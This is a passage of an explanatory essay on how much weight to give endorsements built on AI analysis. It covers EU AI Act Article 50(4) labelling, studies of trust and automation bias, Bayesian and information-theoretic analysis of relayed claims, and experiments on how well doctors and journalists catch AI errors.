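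So most of these writers were probably not hiding anything their paper had publicly told them to disclose. Some may have used AI only to tidy their sentences, which many people would not think worth mentioning. Readers can't tell these writers from those who let AI do the reporting, because both kinds of article usually don't disclose the AI use.

Asking directly can get further, provided that the question goes to the person who did the work. The chief constable's denials in the Birmingham case show why, since he was apparently going by what others had told him. It also helps to ask whether the AI found the studies, summarised them or judged the whole question. (What a full disclosure should contain is a matter for the endorser's own checks before publication.)

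### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure. Under the second part of Article 50(4), an organisation or professional that uses AI to generate or manipulate text must say so if it publishes the text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control *and* a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime are also exempt.

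The European Commission (2026) explained these terms in its guidelines. A text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, the environment and economic developments that people may want to debate. If the tenants' association were in an EU country and posted its press release online, the release would almost certainly qualify. The duty would fall on the association, not on the analyst personally.

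The guidelines exclude private correspondence, an organisation's internal documents and a consultant's AI-assisted advice to a client on complying with the law. Much of the AI analysis behind an endorsement appears in documents like these. A report to a closed committee, like the one West Midlands Police gave the safety group in Birmingham, would probably not count as published even in a country where the Act applied.

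The law also covers AI-generated *text*, so it has the same limitation as the detectors. If the analyst copies the AI's paragraph about rents, the association must label it unless the exemption applies. But if he rewrites the same finding in his own words, there is arguably no AI-generated text left to label.

#### The exemption for reviewed text

Under the Commission's standard for human review, one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice. Spell-checking, a written policy that nobody applies, review by another AI system and quick approval without engaging with the content do not count. If anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the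 final approval, the exemption no longer applies.

A reviewer who met this standard would usually have evaluated the claim, or at least tried to. The difficulty is that readers can't see the review. Article 50(4) does not require publishers to announce that they are relying on the exemption, or to say who reviewed the text and what they compared it with. An unlabelled press release about rents could therefore mean any of the following:

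- nobody used AI;
- an AI system wrote the text and a housing expert checked it thoroughly;
- an AI system wrote the text, a manager skimmed it, and the association wrongly believes that this was enough;
- an AI system did the analysis and a person wrote the text;
- the association ignored the law.

Voters can't tell from a missing label which of the five cases applies, and in the last three they may be relying on a claim that no human has evaluated. In one of the Commission's own examples, an AI-generated public safety warning needs no label if an official approves it before the responsible agency sends it out. The agency has complied if the official tested the warning but not if the official merely signed it, and citizens receive the same message either way.

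A label is also an unreliable sign that nobody properly reviewed the text. The law requires a label only on text that hasn't had a proper review, but a cautious publisher may add one to text that its experts have checked line by line.

The guidelines say publishers should make the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find, for example in a website's legal information. A reporter would then know whom to ask about the review, though this doesn't reveal the review itself.

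#### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the labelling duty in place. A marked-up text of the Act by another law firm, Osborne Clarke (2026), shows changes to Article 50's paragraph on codes of practice but apparently none to Article 50(4).

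The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the grace period until 2 December 2026 covers only the separate duty of AI companies to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August. An association that publishes AI text gets no extra time. It does not have to label text that it generated before 2 August, though the Commission encourages it to.

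National market surveillance authorities will handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Publishers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to having policies for human review before publication, and media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Organisations that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way and may receive more requests for information. Regulators can therefore ask for evidence of a review, but Article 50(4) doesn't give readers that power.

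### How people judge an expert who uses AI

Suppose the voter does find out. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested how people judge a human expert and an AI system when they can see both at work. They analysed answers from 157 participants recruited online. Each participant played a student planning a semester's courses with an academic adviser, in a simulation that used screenshots and messages. Participants could not check the adviser's guidance themselves.

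The experiment had six conditions, and each participant saw only one. The adviser worked alone with a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or worked while an AI assistant monitored the conversation automatically. In half of the conditions, the student chose valid courses. In the other half, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser missed it at first, then either caught the mistake using the rule book or had it pointed out by the AI. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule.

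Afterwards, participants rated the adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence, their general trust in the adviser, and how likely they would be to use the adviser again. Those who had seen an AI assistant also rated the assistant, and the adviser and assistant as a team. The average ratings for expertise and future use, both on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| How the adviser worked | Expertise, no error | Expertise, error | Would use again, no error | Would use again, error |
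|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 6.38 | 5.37 | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Asked AI to check | 6.13 | 5.20 | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI monitored automatically | 6.01 | 5.45 | 5.93 | 5.32 |

Participants rated the adviser lower on every measure after an error, even though someone corrected it in the same conversation. General trust in the adviser who worked alone fell from about 85 to 64 on a 100-point scale. Participants trusted the AI about as much when it had corrected the adviser as when it had found nothing to correct. Ratings of the team fell on two of three questions.

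In the table, willingness to use the adviser again fell by almost two points without AI and by only 0.6 with automatic monitoring, but this difference was not statistically significant. A further analysis favoured the hypothesis that it made no difference whether the adviser called on the AI or the AI monitored automatically. The study had slightly less than the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a smaller one.

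Kim and colleagues conclude that people kept holding the human responsible, but they infer this from the trust ratings and did not ask about responsibility. They also point out that the AI was always right. Participants never saw it fail or learned how it reached its answers, so they had little basis for changing their minds about it.

A follow-up by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment to medicine. The 166 participants watched a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot and imagined being the patient. The technician made two mistakes or none, and worked with a reference book, an AI system that he consulted, or an AI system that monitored him throughout. The scan always succeeded in the end. When the researchers combined these results with the earlier ones, errors again lowered every rating of the human expert but had no significant effect on trust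 in the AI or in the team. The researchers did not directly test whether the expert lost more trust than the AI.

This time, participants' ratings of the technician's expertise depended on how AI entered the work. Averaged over good and bad performance, the ratings were 4.61 when he used the reference book, 4.99 when he consulted the AI and 5.71 when the AI monitored him automatically. Only the last differed reliably from the others. In the advising experiment, the corresponding ratings had all been close together. The higher stakes of medicine might explain the change, but so might the researchers' switch from an interactive simulation to a video.

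Neither experiment found that people think less of an expert *because* AI is visibly involved, which is encouraging for endorsers who want to be open about using it. But the AI in both studies checked a human's work and was never wrong, whereas the association's analyst passed on an AI's judgement that nobody had checked. The experiments suggest that if the rent forecast fails, tenants will blame the association, and that it will gain little by blaming the software. We can't infer from them how tenants would react if they learned about the AI beforehand.

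### Whether the cost of disclosure rewards concealment

Research on labels comes closer to answering that question, and its results are less encouraging. In the studies that Russell and colleagues review, readers generally find a text less credible when they are told that a machine wrote it, even when the text is identical. Russell and colleagues also cite surveys in which 56 percent of Americans said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew that AI had written it. Only 19 percent of respondents were comfortable with AI-generated news, and 30 percent were comfortable with news that combined human and AI writing.

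The same review mentions that labels often fail to make a text less persuasive. If both results hold for endorsements, a voter who sees a label might think less of the tenants' association and still believe that the bill will lower rents. Disclosing its use of AI would then hurt the association's reputation without better protecting the voter against an error.

Some loss of trust is reasonable, since the association may know less than the voter assumed, but the loss falls on those who disclose their AI use. Suppose, for illustration, that admitting AI use lowers trust in the association by 10 points and being found out lowers it by 40. Keeping quiet then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of discovery is below one in four. The chance is probably much lower than that if an analyst deletes the tags and rewrites the AI's answer in his own words.

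This evidence doesn't prove that endorsers conceal AI use for fear of losing trust, because the newspaper figures could equally reflect writers who had no disclosure rule to follow and never thought about disclosing. But if only conscientious people disclose their AI use, readers who trust them less for it will end up favouring those who don't.

Readers can avoid this by treating silence about AI with some of the same doubt as an admission, since an endorser who doesn't mention AI might still have used it. An endorser who says "we used AI to find the studies, and our housing officer read them and rejected two" should normally get more trust than one who says nothing, because they have told the voter more about the grounds for the claim.

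Editors and committees can do more, because they can question everyone before they publish or decide. Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers ask outside contributors, when they submit an article, to state whether they used AI, and that reporters keep notes of their own use. If every contributor has to answer, an honest one no longer stands out for admitting to AI use. Anyone who wants to hide it has to lie in writing, which is riskier than not mentioning it.

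## Calculating how much an endorsement should count

After the association's analyst admits that he copied the rent claim from an AI system, the voter still has to decide how strongly to believe it. She can calculate this with elementary probability if she estimates how often the AI, and the people who passed on its answer, would support a true claim and how often they would support a false one. Nobody has measured these rates for housing bills, so the figures below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

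### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 75 percent has odds of 3 to 1. The rule takes one multiplication:

*odds after the endorsement = odds before the endorsement × likelihood ratio*

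The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a group endorses 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, the ratio is 4, so its endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, for example from 3 to 1 up to 12 to 1. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, so odds of 12 to 1 give 12 ÷ 13, or about 92 percent.

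How often a group endorses false claims matters as much as how often it endorses true ones. If a group endorses 95 percent of true claims and 95 percent of false ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and its endorsement is no evidence that a claim is true. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, treats an expert's yes-or-no judgement like a blood test. Both are evidence if the share of true cases they get right and the share of false cases they get right add up to more than 100 percent. The group in this example gets 95 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false claims right, which adds up to exactly 100.

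### One AI answer, three ways of handling it

Suppose the voter starts with even odds that the bill will lower rents. The AI answers yes to 90 percent of true claims of this kind and to 20 percent of false ones. If the analyst relays every yes, the association's endorsement is as probable as the AI's yes, so its likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5. The odds rise from even to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 percent.

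Now suppose he uses rent data from other cities to test each claim that the AI supports. His test passes 95 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. The combined ratio is 4.5 × (95 ÷ 30), or 14.25, and the probability rises to 93 percent.

He might instead read the AI's answer first and, swayed by it, look only for studies that agree. This check passes 99 percent of the true claims but also 90 percent of the false ones. The combined ratio is 4.95 and the probability 83 percent, so his check adds little more than one percentage point. The table shows what would happen to 2,000 claims, half of them true.

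| What the analyst does with each yes | True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Likelihood ratio | Probability that an endorsed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relays it | 900 | 200 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Tests it independently | 855 | 60 | 14.25 | 93% |
| Checks it, but the AI's answer sways him | 891 | 180 | 4.95 | 83% |

The rates for the analyst's checks apply to claims that the AI has already supported. This matters because some false claims are harder to spot than others. If the AI and the analyst rely on the same misleading study, he will pass far more than 30 percent of the AI's mistakes, even if he catches most other false claims.

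The table also shows how far off the voter's confidence will be if she misjudges what the association did. If she assumes there was an independent test but the analyst only relayed the answer, she will be 93 percent sure of a claim when she should be 82 percent sure. She will expect about one such claim in 15 to be false, but between one in five and one in six will actually be false.

### The starting odds and the rejection rate

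Even odds are a reasonable starting point for a voter with no opinion about the bill. If most bills that promise lower rents have failed, she might start at 10 percent instead, or odds of 1 to 9. A relayed yes would then raise her estimate to only 33 percent, and an independently tested yes would raise it to 61 percent. Lahno calls evidence *decisive* if it raises the probability of a claim above one half. By that standard, the relayed endorsement supports the claim but is not decisive.

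An outsider can ask the association how many of the AI's suggestions it drops. This is easier to learn than how many false claims it passes, which outsiders can rarely find out because they would need to know which claims are false. In the example, the AI supports 1,100 of the 2,000 claims. The independent test drops 185 of them, or 17 percent, and the swayed check drops 29, or less than 3 percent. If the association reports dropping 5 percent, or 55 claims, then even if all 55 were false, 900 true claims and 145 false ones would remain, so the probability that an endorsed claim is true could not exceed 86 percent. A high rejection rate proves much less, because the association could be dropping true claims.

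The same question is useful for endorsers with a stake in the outcome. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have tested better drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But a favourable verdict is weaker evidence when it comes from a source that almost always gives one.

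When a checker who almost always agrees rejects a claim, the rejection counts for a lot. The swayed analyst rejects 1 percent of the true claims that the AI supports and 10 percent of the false ones. If he rejects the rent claim, the odds fall from 4.5 to 0.45, and the probability from 82 to 31 percent. If two more analysts with the same habits separately approved the claim, the probability would still be only 35 percent. Counting votes would give the wrong answer here, because one analyst's rejection is much stronger evidence than another's approval. Lahno objects to majority voting among experts for this reason. People who favour it tend to assume that an expert's yes and no are equally trustworthy. Without that assumption, following the majority can be a mistake even if all the experts are equally competent and judge independently.

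### How a chain can do worse than the AI alone

Suppose the analyst relays the AI's answer to a press officer, who passes it to a reporter, whose story goes to a headline writer. The press officer, reporter and headline writer each reverse the answer 5 percent of the time, for example by turning "no clear effect" into "lower rents". The voter receives the AI's original answer about 86 percent of the time, either because nobody reverses it or because two people do and their mistakes cancel out. She now hears a yes for 79 percent of true claims and 28 percent of false ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.8 and the probability to about 74 percent.

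Most of the drop in probability comes from false claims that the AI correctly rejected but the people then endorsed. The AI rejected 800 of the 1,000 false claims, so reversing even a small share of those rejections adds many false endorsements to the original 200. If the three people only changed rejections to endorsements, the probability would still be about 74 percent.

Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that the strength of our beliefs should depend on how probable the evidence makes them, and that testimony loses force with each step away from the original witness. The example supports his point about testimony as long as the later links add only mistakes. With ten links instead of three, the probability would be 62 percent, and with enough links the voter would be back at even odds.

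An intermediary can also make the AI's answer weaker evidence by asking for it again. Suppose the analyst wants a yes, so he asks the AI up to three times and reports any yes he gets. If the runs are independent given whether the claim is true, he gets at least one yes for 99.9 percent of true claims and 48.8 percent of false ones. The likelihood ratio is just over 2, and the probability that the claim is true after he reports a yes is about 67 percent.

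The voter can reach that figure only if she knows about his habit. If she thinks he asked once, she will give the claim an 82 percent chance of being true. The analyst also knows which answers he got, which neither figure takes into account. If he got two noes before the yes, he should put the probability at about 7 percent, so he is endorsing a claim that his own evidence suggests is very likely false.

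The runs may not be independent, since they come from the same system and may share its gaps. If the AI repeated its first answer every time, asking again would leave the probability at 82 percent. Real systems probably fall between full independence and exact repetition. The analyst could avoid the problem by reporting every answer, including the noes.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has a general result about chains like these. Let *T* be the truth about the bill, *A* the AI's output and *E* the endorsement. Suppose that once we know *A*, knowing *T* as well would not help us predict whether the association endorses the claim. The truth then affects the endorsement only through the AI, and the three form a chain, *T* → *A* → *E*. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a university course on information theory, illustrates such a chain with a yes-or-no signal that one link sometimes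 reverses and the next link corrupts further. For every chain of this kind,

*I*(*T*; *E*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *A*)

Here *I* stands for *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. This formula, the *data-processing inequality*, means that if the endorsement depends on the truth only through the AI's output, it cannot carry more information about the truth than that output does.

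Information is usually measured in bits, and it takes one bit to settle a question that starts at even odds. In the example, the AI's answer carries about 0.40 bits of information about the rent claim. After the three unreliable links, the message carries about 0.20 bits. About half of the information is lost, even though the probability that a claim is true when the voter hears it endorsed drops by only eight percentage points.

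The inequality concerns an average over all possible answers. A similar limit applies to any single endorsement. Its likelihood ratio cannot exceed that of the strongest AI output that could have led to it. If the AI gives a single yes-or-no answer and the endorsers only relay its yes, the ratio cannot exceed 4.5, regardless of their seniority or number.

The limit no longer applies when the intermediary has evidence of their own. The independent test reached 14.25 because the analyst's rent data came from other cities and not from the AI. Local knowledge can have the same effect. A caseworker at the association might have watched rents in the neighbourhood for ten years and drop AI answers that don't fit what she has seen. Her judgement may be rough, but it means the endorsement rests partly on evidence that didn't come from the AI.

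An analyst without outside evidence can still be useful. Suppose the AI produces a forty-page report whose tables contradict its conclusion. An analyst can notice this from the report alone, and so stays within the limit. But the voter won't read forty pages, so an endorsement from someone who would have spotted the contradiction is worth more to her than a bare yes from the AI. A relay can also explain the result in language she understands, which helps her even though it adds no evidence for the claim.

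### Whether a follower's agreement adds weight

Suppose a newspaper columnist also endorses the rent claim. Should the voter become more confident? In 2001 Goldman set out a calculation for this question. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is the association's ratio multiplied by this fraction:

*P*(columnist agrees | association endorses and claim is true) ÷ *P*(columnist agrees | association endorses and claim is false)

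*P* means "the probability that", and the vertical bar means "given that". Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower is certain to agree with him whether the claim is true or false, so the fraction is 1 ÷ 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if the guru is usually right and his followers are therefore right just as often.

The columnist's agreement can be worthless even if she doesn't repeat everything the association claims. If she repeats 80 percent of its claims, or 40 percent, but is no more likely to repeat a true one than a false one, the fraction is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. *Belief Dependence*, by Barnett, gives a similar example in which a student rolls a die during an exam. He copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite.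 The student will usually be right if his neighbour is, but anyone who has seen the neighbour's answer learns nothing from the student's. Barnett adds that someone who has seen only the student's answer can still learn from the neighbour's, just as an original document can be useful to someone who already has a photocopy. A voter who has read only the press release could therefore still learn something from the AI's own answer.

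According to Goldman, the columnist's endorsement adds weight only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. She might reach her view independently of the association, as a second eyewitness does. She might also start from the association's reasons, think of objections it never considered, and answer them. In both cases she could have rejected the claim even though the association accepted it.

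The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat experts as independent until we have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their views from a common source even when they don't directly influence each other. He concluded that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

#### Choosing whom to follow

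Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle "is not in general true" and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecast. Suppose several sensible people believe a forecaster because they know her record. They might be bad at predicting the weather but good at picking forecasters, so their belief in her is a reason to trust her. On Coady's account, Goldman was wrong to assume that the forecast's probability stays the same when we learn that they believe her.

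This ability to recognise who is well informed is called *meta-expertise*. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the reply persuasive. He applies it to climate science, where most researchers may rely on a few colleagues for a particular result. Because climate scientists are good judges of each other's competence, their agreement still gives a layperson strong reason to believe the result.

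Suppose the voter thinks the AI is equally likely to be the good system described above or a worthless one that answers yes to 60 percent of all claims, true or false. A yes then brings her probability that the rent claim is true to only 65 percent. She then learns that the analyst accepted the answer. He never tested the rent claim, but he has compared several AI systems' past forecasts with what later happened to rents, so he accepts 90 percent of the good system's answers and only 10 percent of the worthless one's. His acceptance raises her probability to 78 percent.

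Goldman's calculation gives the same result. A yes is more likely to have come from the good system if the claim is true, so the analyst accepts 58 percent of yeses when the claim is true and 30 percent when it is false. He is therefore discriminating by Goldman's definition, although he knows nothing about this particular claim. The dispute is thus partly about how uncertain the voter is about the original source. If she already knew that the AI was the good system, she would be 82 percent confident in the claim without the analyst, and his acceptance would add nothing.

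Barnett reaches a similar conclusion in answering another critic, Jennifer Lackey, who denies that dependent opinions are worthless. She argues that a follower who exercises judgement adds support, while one who parrots a source isn't that source's intellectual equal. For Barnett, what matters is whether we could have predicted the agreement. If we know beforehand that a student has vetted his neighbour and will copy her answer, we should trust her more because of the vetting, but we learn nothing more when he copies it.

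He treats double-checking the same way. A student who rereads every copied answer but never changes one adds nothing, but the student's agreement does count if he has an even chance of finding any mistake. In the housing example, a check that caught half of the AI's false claims and never rejected a true one would double the likelihood ratio to 9 and raise the probability to 90 percent.

People who have never met can also agree predictably. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, using a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody can misapply. Their unanimous verdict deserves 90 percent confidence, the same as one person's verdict. Likewise, if several endorsers each put the same question to the same AI model, the later endorsements may add little to the first.

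Coady also applies his argument to rumours, disagreeing with Locke. According to Alexandra, Coady thinks the case for believing a rumour usually gets stronger as it spreads, because people tend to repeat what they find plausible and drop what they don't, so each person weakly tests whether it is true. Alexandra objects that a story can seem plausible because it fits a group's prejudices, as with the medieval slander that Jews murdered Christian children. But he cites research showing that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so over time. Colleagues care whether these rumours are true, often have relevant information, and know who is unreliable.

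A chain can therefore strengthen or weaken a claim, depending on what each person does before passing it on. Adding the press officer to the chain can help if she has handled housing policy for years and stops claims that conflict with what she knows. But if she asks only whether the claim sounds right, she will probably pass on a well-written AI answer whether it is true or false.

### When relaying beats judging

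An analyst who relies on his own judgement instead of relaying AI answers may serve the voter worse. Suppose that without the AI he would endorse 60 percent of true claims about rents and 40 percent of false ones, perhaps because he has two days and no training in economics. His endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise the voter's confidence in a claim from 50 to only 60 percent. Relaying the AI's yes would raise it to 82 percent.

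In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the further argument that if a source reliably does better than you, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two risks making you less accurate. In the example, half of the claims are true, and the AI classifies 85 percent correctly and the analyst 60 percent. If the analyst tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, he would get only 72.5 percent right, assuming their mistakes are independent.

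But this shows only that giving both views equal weight is a mistake. If the analyst weighs them by Bayes' rule, he should be 87 percent confident in a yes from the AI when his own opinion agrees and 75 percent confident when it doesn't. His opinion is too weak to overturn the AI's answer, but it should still affect how confident the association sounds.

Lange also rejects full replacement. In his view, the AI's output should count as one reason among others, though normally a strong one. He would have users defer by default to a system with an established advantage, and withhold or revisit that deference in any of four situations:

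- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there are signs of systematic bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how well people do when they follow the rule. It also depends on knowing the system's record on the kind of claim at issue. The case for relaying the rent claim rests entirely on the assumed rates of 90 and 20 percent. If those rates came from claims about large cities and the bill applied to a small town, the analyst would have no good reason to use them.

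He might also know that rents rose in a neighbouring town after it passed a similar bill, a fact the AI's answer didn't mention. That rise would have to be 4.5 times as probable if the claim were false as if it were true to bring the claim back down to even odds. A town's rents can rise for many reasons, so he would need to find out why these rose before letting the example outweigh the AI's answer.

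## Testing whether the endorser's check catches AI errors

In the housing example, the analyst's independent test was assumed to let through 30 percent of the AI's false claims, and the check swayed by the AI's answer was assumed to let through 90 percent. Researchers have measured how well real people catch AI errors, mostly by showing doctors AI advice that is sometimes wrong. The results depend heavily on what the reviewer checks.

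### Four questions a check can answer

If the tenants' association says someone checked the AI's analysis, the check could have answered any of four questions. The times in the table are rough estimates for a short policy briefing.

| Question | How to answer it | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | Look up the title and the author | Anyone, in a few minutes per source |
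| Does the source support the claim? | Read the relevant passage next to the AI's sentence | A careful journalist, campaigner or official, in up to an hour per source, though technical papers may need a specialist |
| Is the reasoning sound? | Work out whether the conclusion follows from the sources and whether they fit this case | Someone trained in the subject, in hours or days |
| What is missing? | Search for the evidence separately and compare | Someone who knows the field, in a day or more |

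No5, a barristers' chambers, points out that a fake citation is easy to spot because it doesn't match any entry in an outside register. Checking that sources exist removes the most embarrassing errors, but an answer that cites only real cases can still misinterpret them, omit the strongest point on the other side, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.

Most journalists and campaigners can also compare a source with what the AI wrote about it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries that three web browsers produced from 13,777 news articles. On average, the article fully supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 14.7 percent contained something that a reader could not verify from the article. An AI model made these judgements, with some human validation. At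 that rate, a ten-sentence summary would include one or two sentences that its source doesn't fully support, and only someone who opens the article can tell which. Russell and colleagues also cite the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, who found accuracy problems in about 55 percent of AI responses. The two findings are compatible because a response can count as having a problem even if only one of its sentences is inaccurate.

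Judging the reasoning usually takes a specialist. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), experts reviewed documents that an AI system had drafted for drug regulators. They found no critical regulatory errors, but the AI had confused an onset time of 7 hours with one of 11 and had claimed that an effect varied with the dose when it didn't. Anyone who compared the draft with the study could have caught the wrong time, but the mistake about doses is much harder to see without training in reading such results.

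The same experts found that the drafts were unfit to submit because they left out control-group results and details of the methods. Drug studies have fairly standard parts, so a specialist notices when one is missing. A campaigner who asks about rents has no standard list of what the answer should include, so she may not notice that it left out two studies that found no effect.

AI checkers are also weak at finding omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI models that check clinical notes. The researchers tried five kinds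 of remedy, such as rewording the instructions and taking more votes, but none made the models usable for finding omissions.

People do not seem to have this particular blind spot. The same paper cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

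### Automation bias before language models

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that it can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to do nothing because the machine didn't prompt them. The tenants' association could make either mistake by publishing a wrong rent figure or overlooking a harmful clause that the AI's answer left out.

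In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed over-reliance to limited attention. People were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot else to think about.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but the accuracy of very experienced readers still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.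 An analyst who has had ten good answers from an AI system is in much the same position when checking the eleventh.

### Experiments with faulty AI advice

More recent experiments use language models, the kind of AI system that the association's analyst consulted. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

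Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent, and those who received the faulty ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Both groups had the training and worked with AI, so the trial can't show what the training achieved or whether the physicians given faulty recommendations would have done better without AI.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology with and without AI help. Each physician answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

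The AI clearly helped these physicians, but the voter wants to know whether a reviewer improves on the AI, which we can work out from the study's published counts. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, and the physicians would have scored higher if they had copied every answer. They ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, about a third, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the decisions where it was right. They therefore ended up agreeing with 90 percent of its right answers and at most 66 percent of its wrong ones, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the independent test in the housing example.

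*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 70 American doctors, although the study did not plant any errors. The doctors averaged 75 percent with conventional resources and 82 or 85 percent with AI, depending on the order of work. The AI alone scored close to 90 percent, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it. Trials like this one are good evidence that AI can improve a professional's work, but much weaker evidence that the professional's review made the AI's answer more reliable.

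Review can also make the final answer worse than the reviewer's own first judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a tissue sample. They changed their judgement to match the AI's in only 67 of 560 assessments, which suggests they were not easily swayed. But 29 of those changes corrected a mistake, while 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The researchers report the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. That is a share of all assessments, so it doesn't measure how often the experts accepted bad advice when the AI gave it.

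Evidence about journalists is much thinner. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) studied professionals who turned news articles into short videos with AI help, but its table of results covers only two of them. An editor found six major and eight minor errors in their work. The AI had introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones, and the journalists had missed them. Most were writing faults, such as empty dialogue or too few facts. In one script, a character talked about "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a real expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

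Doctors at work may also be less suggestible than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which some physicians used an AI system's assessment of the patient. The researchers could not distinguish those physicians' notes from those of colleagues without it, so wholesale copying seems unlikely. The comparison doesn't show how many AI errors the physicians noticed.

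### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians to judge whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, which is the check an ordinary journalist can most often carry out. CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting citation, and 65.8 percent of the time when they found none.

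The check still let many errors through. Those percentages imply that CORA got 24 of the 192 questions wrong. For 11 of the 24, most raters thought a citation supported the wrong answer. Either they misread the source or the source itself supported the wrong answer, perhaps because it concerned a different kind of patient. A study of rents in large cities could mislead the association's analyst in the same way, even if the AI summarised it perfectly.

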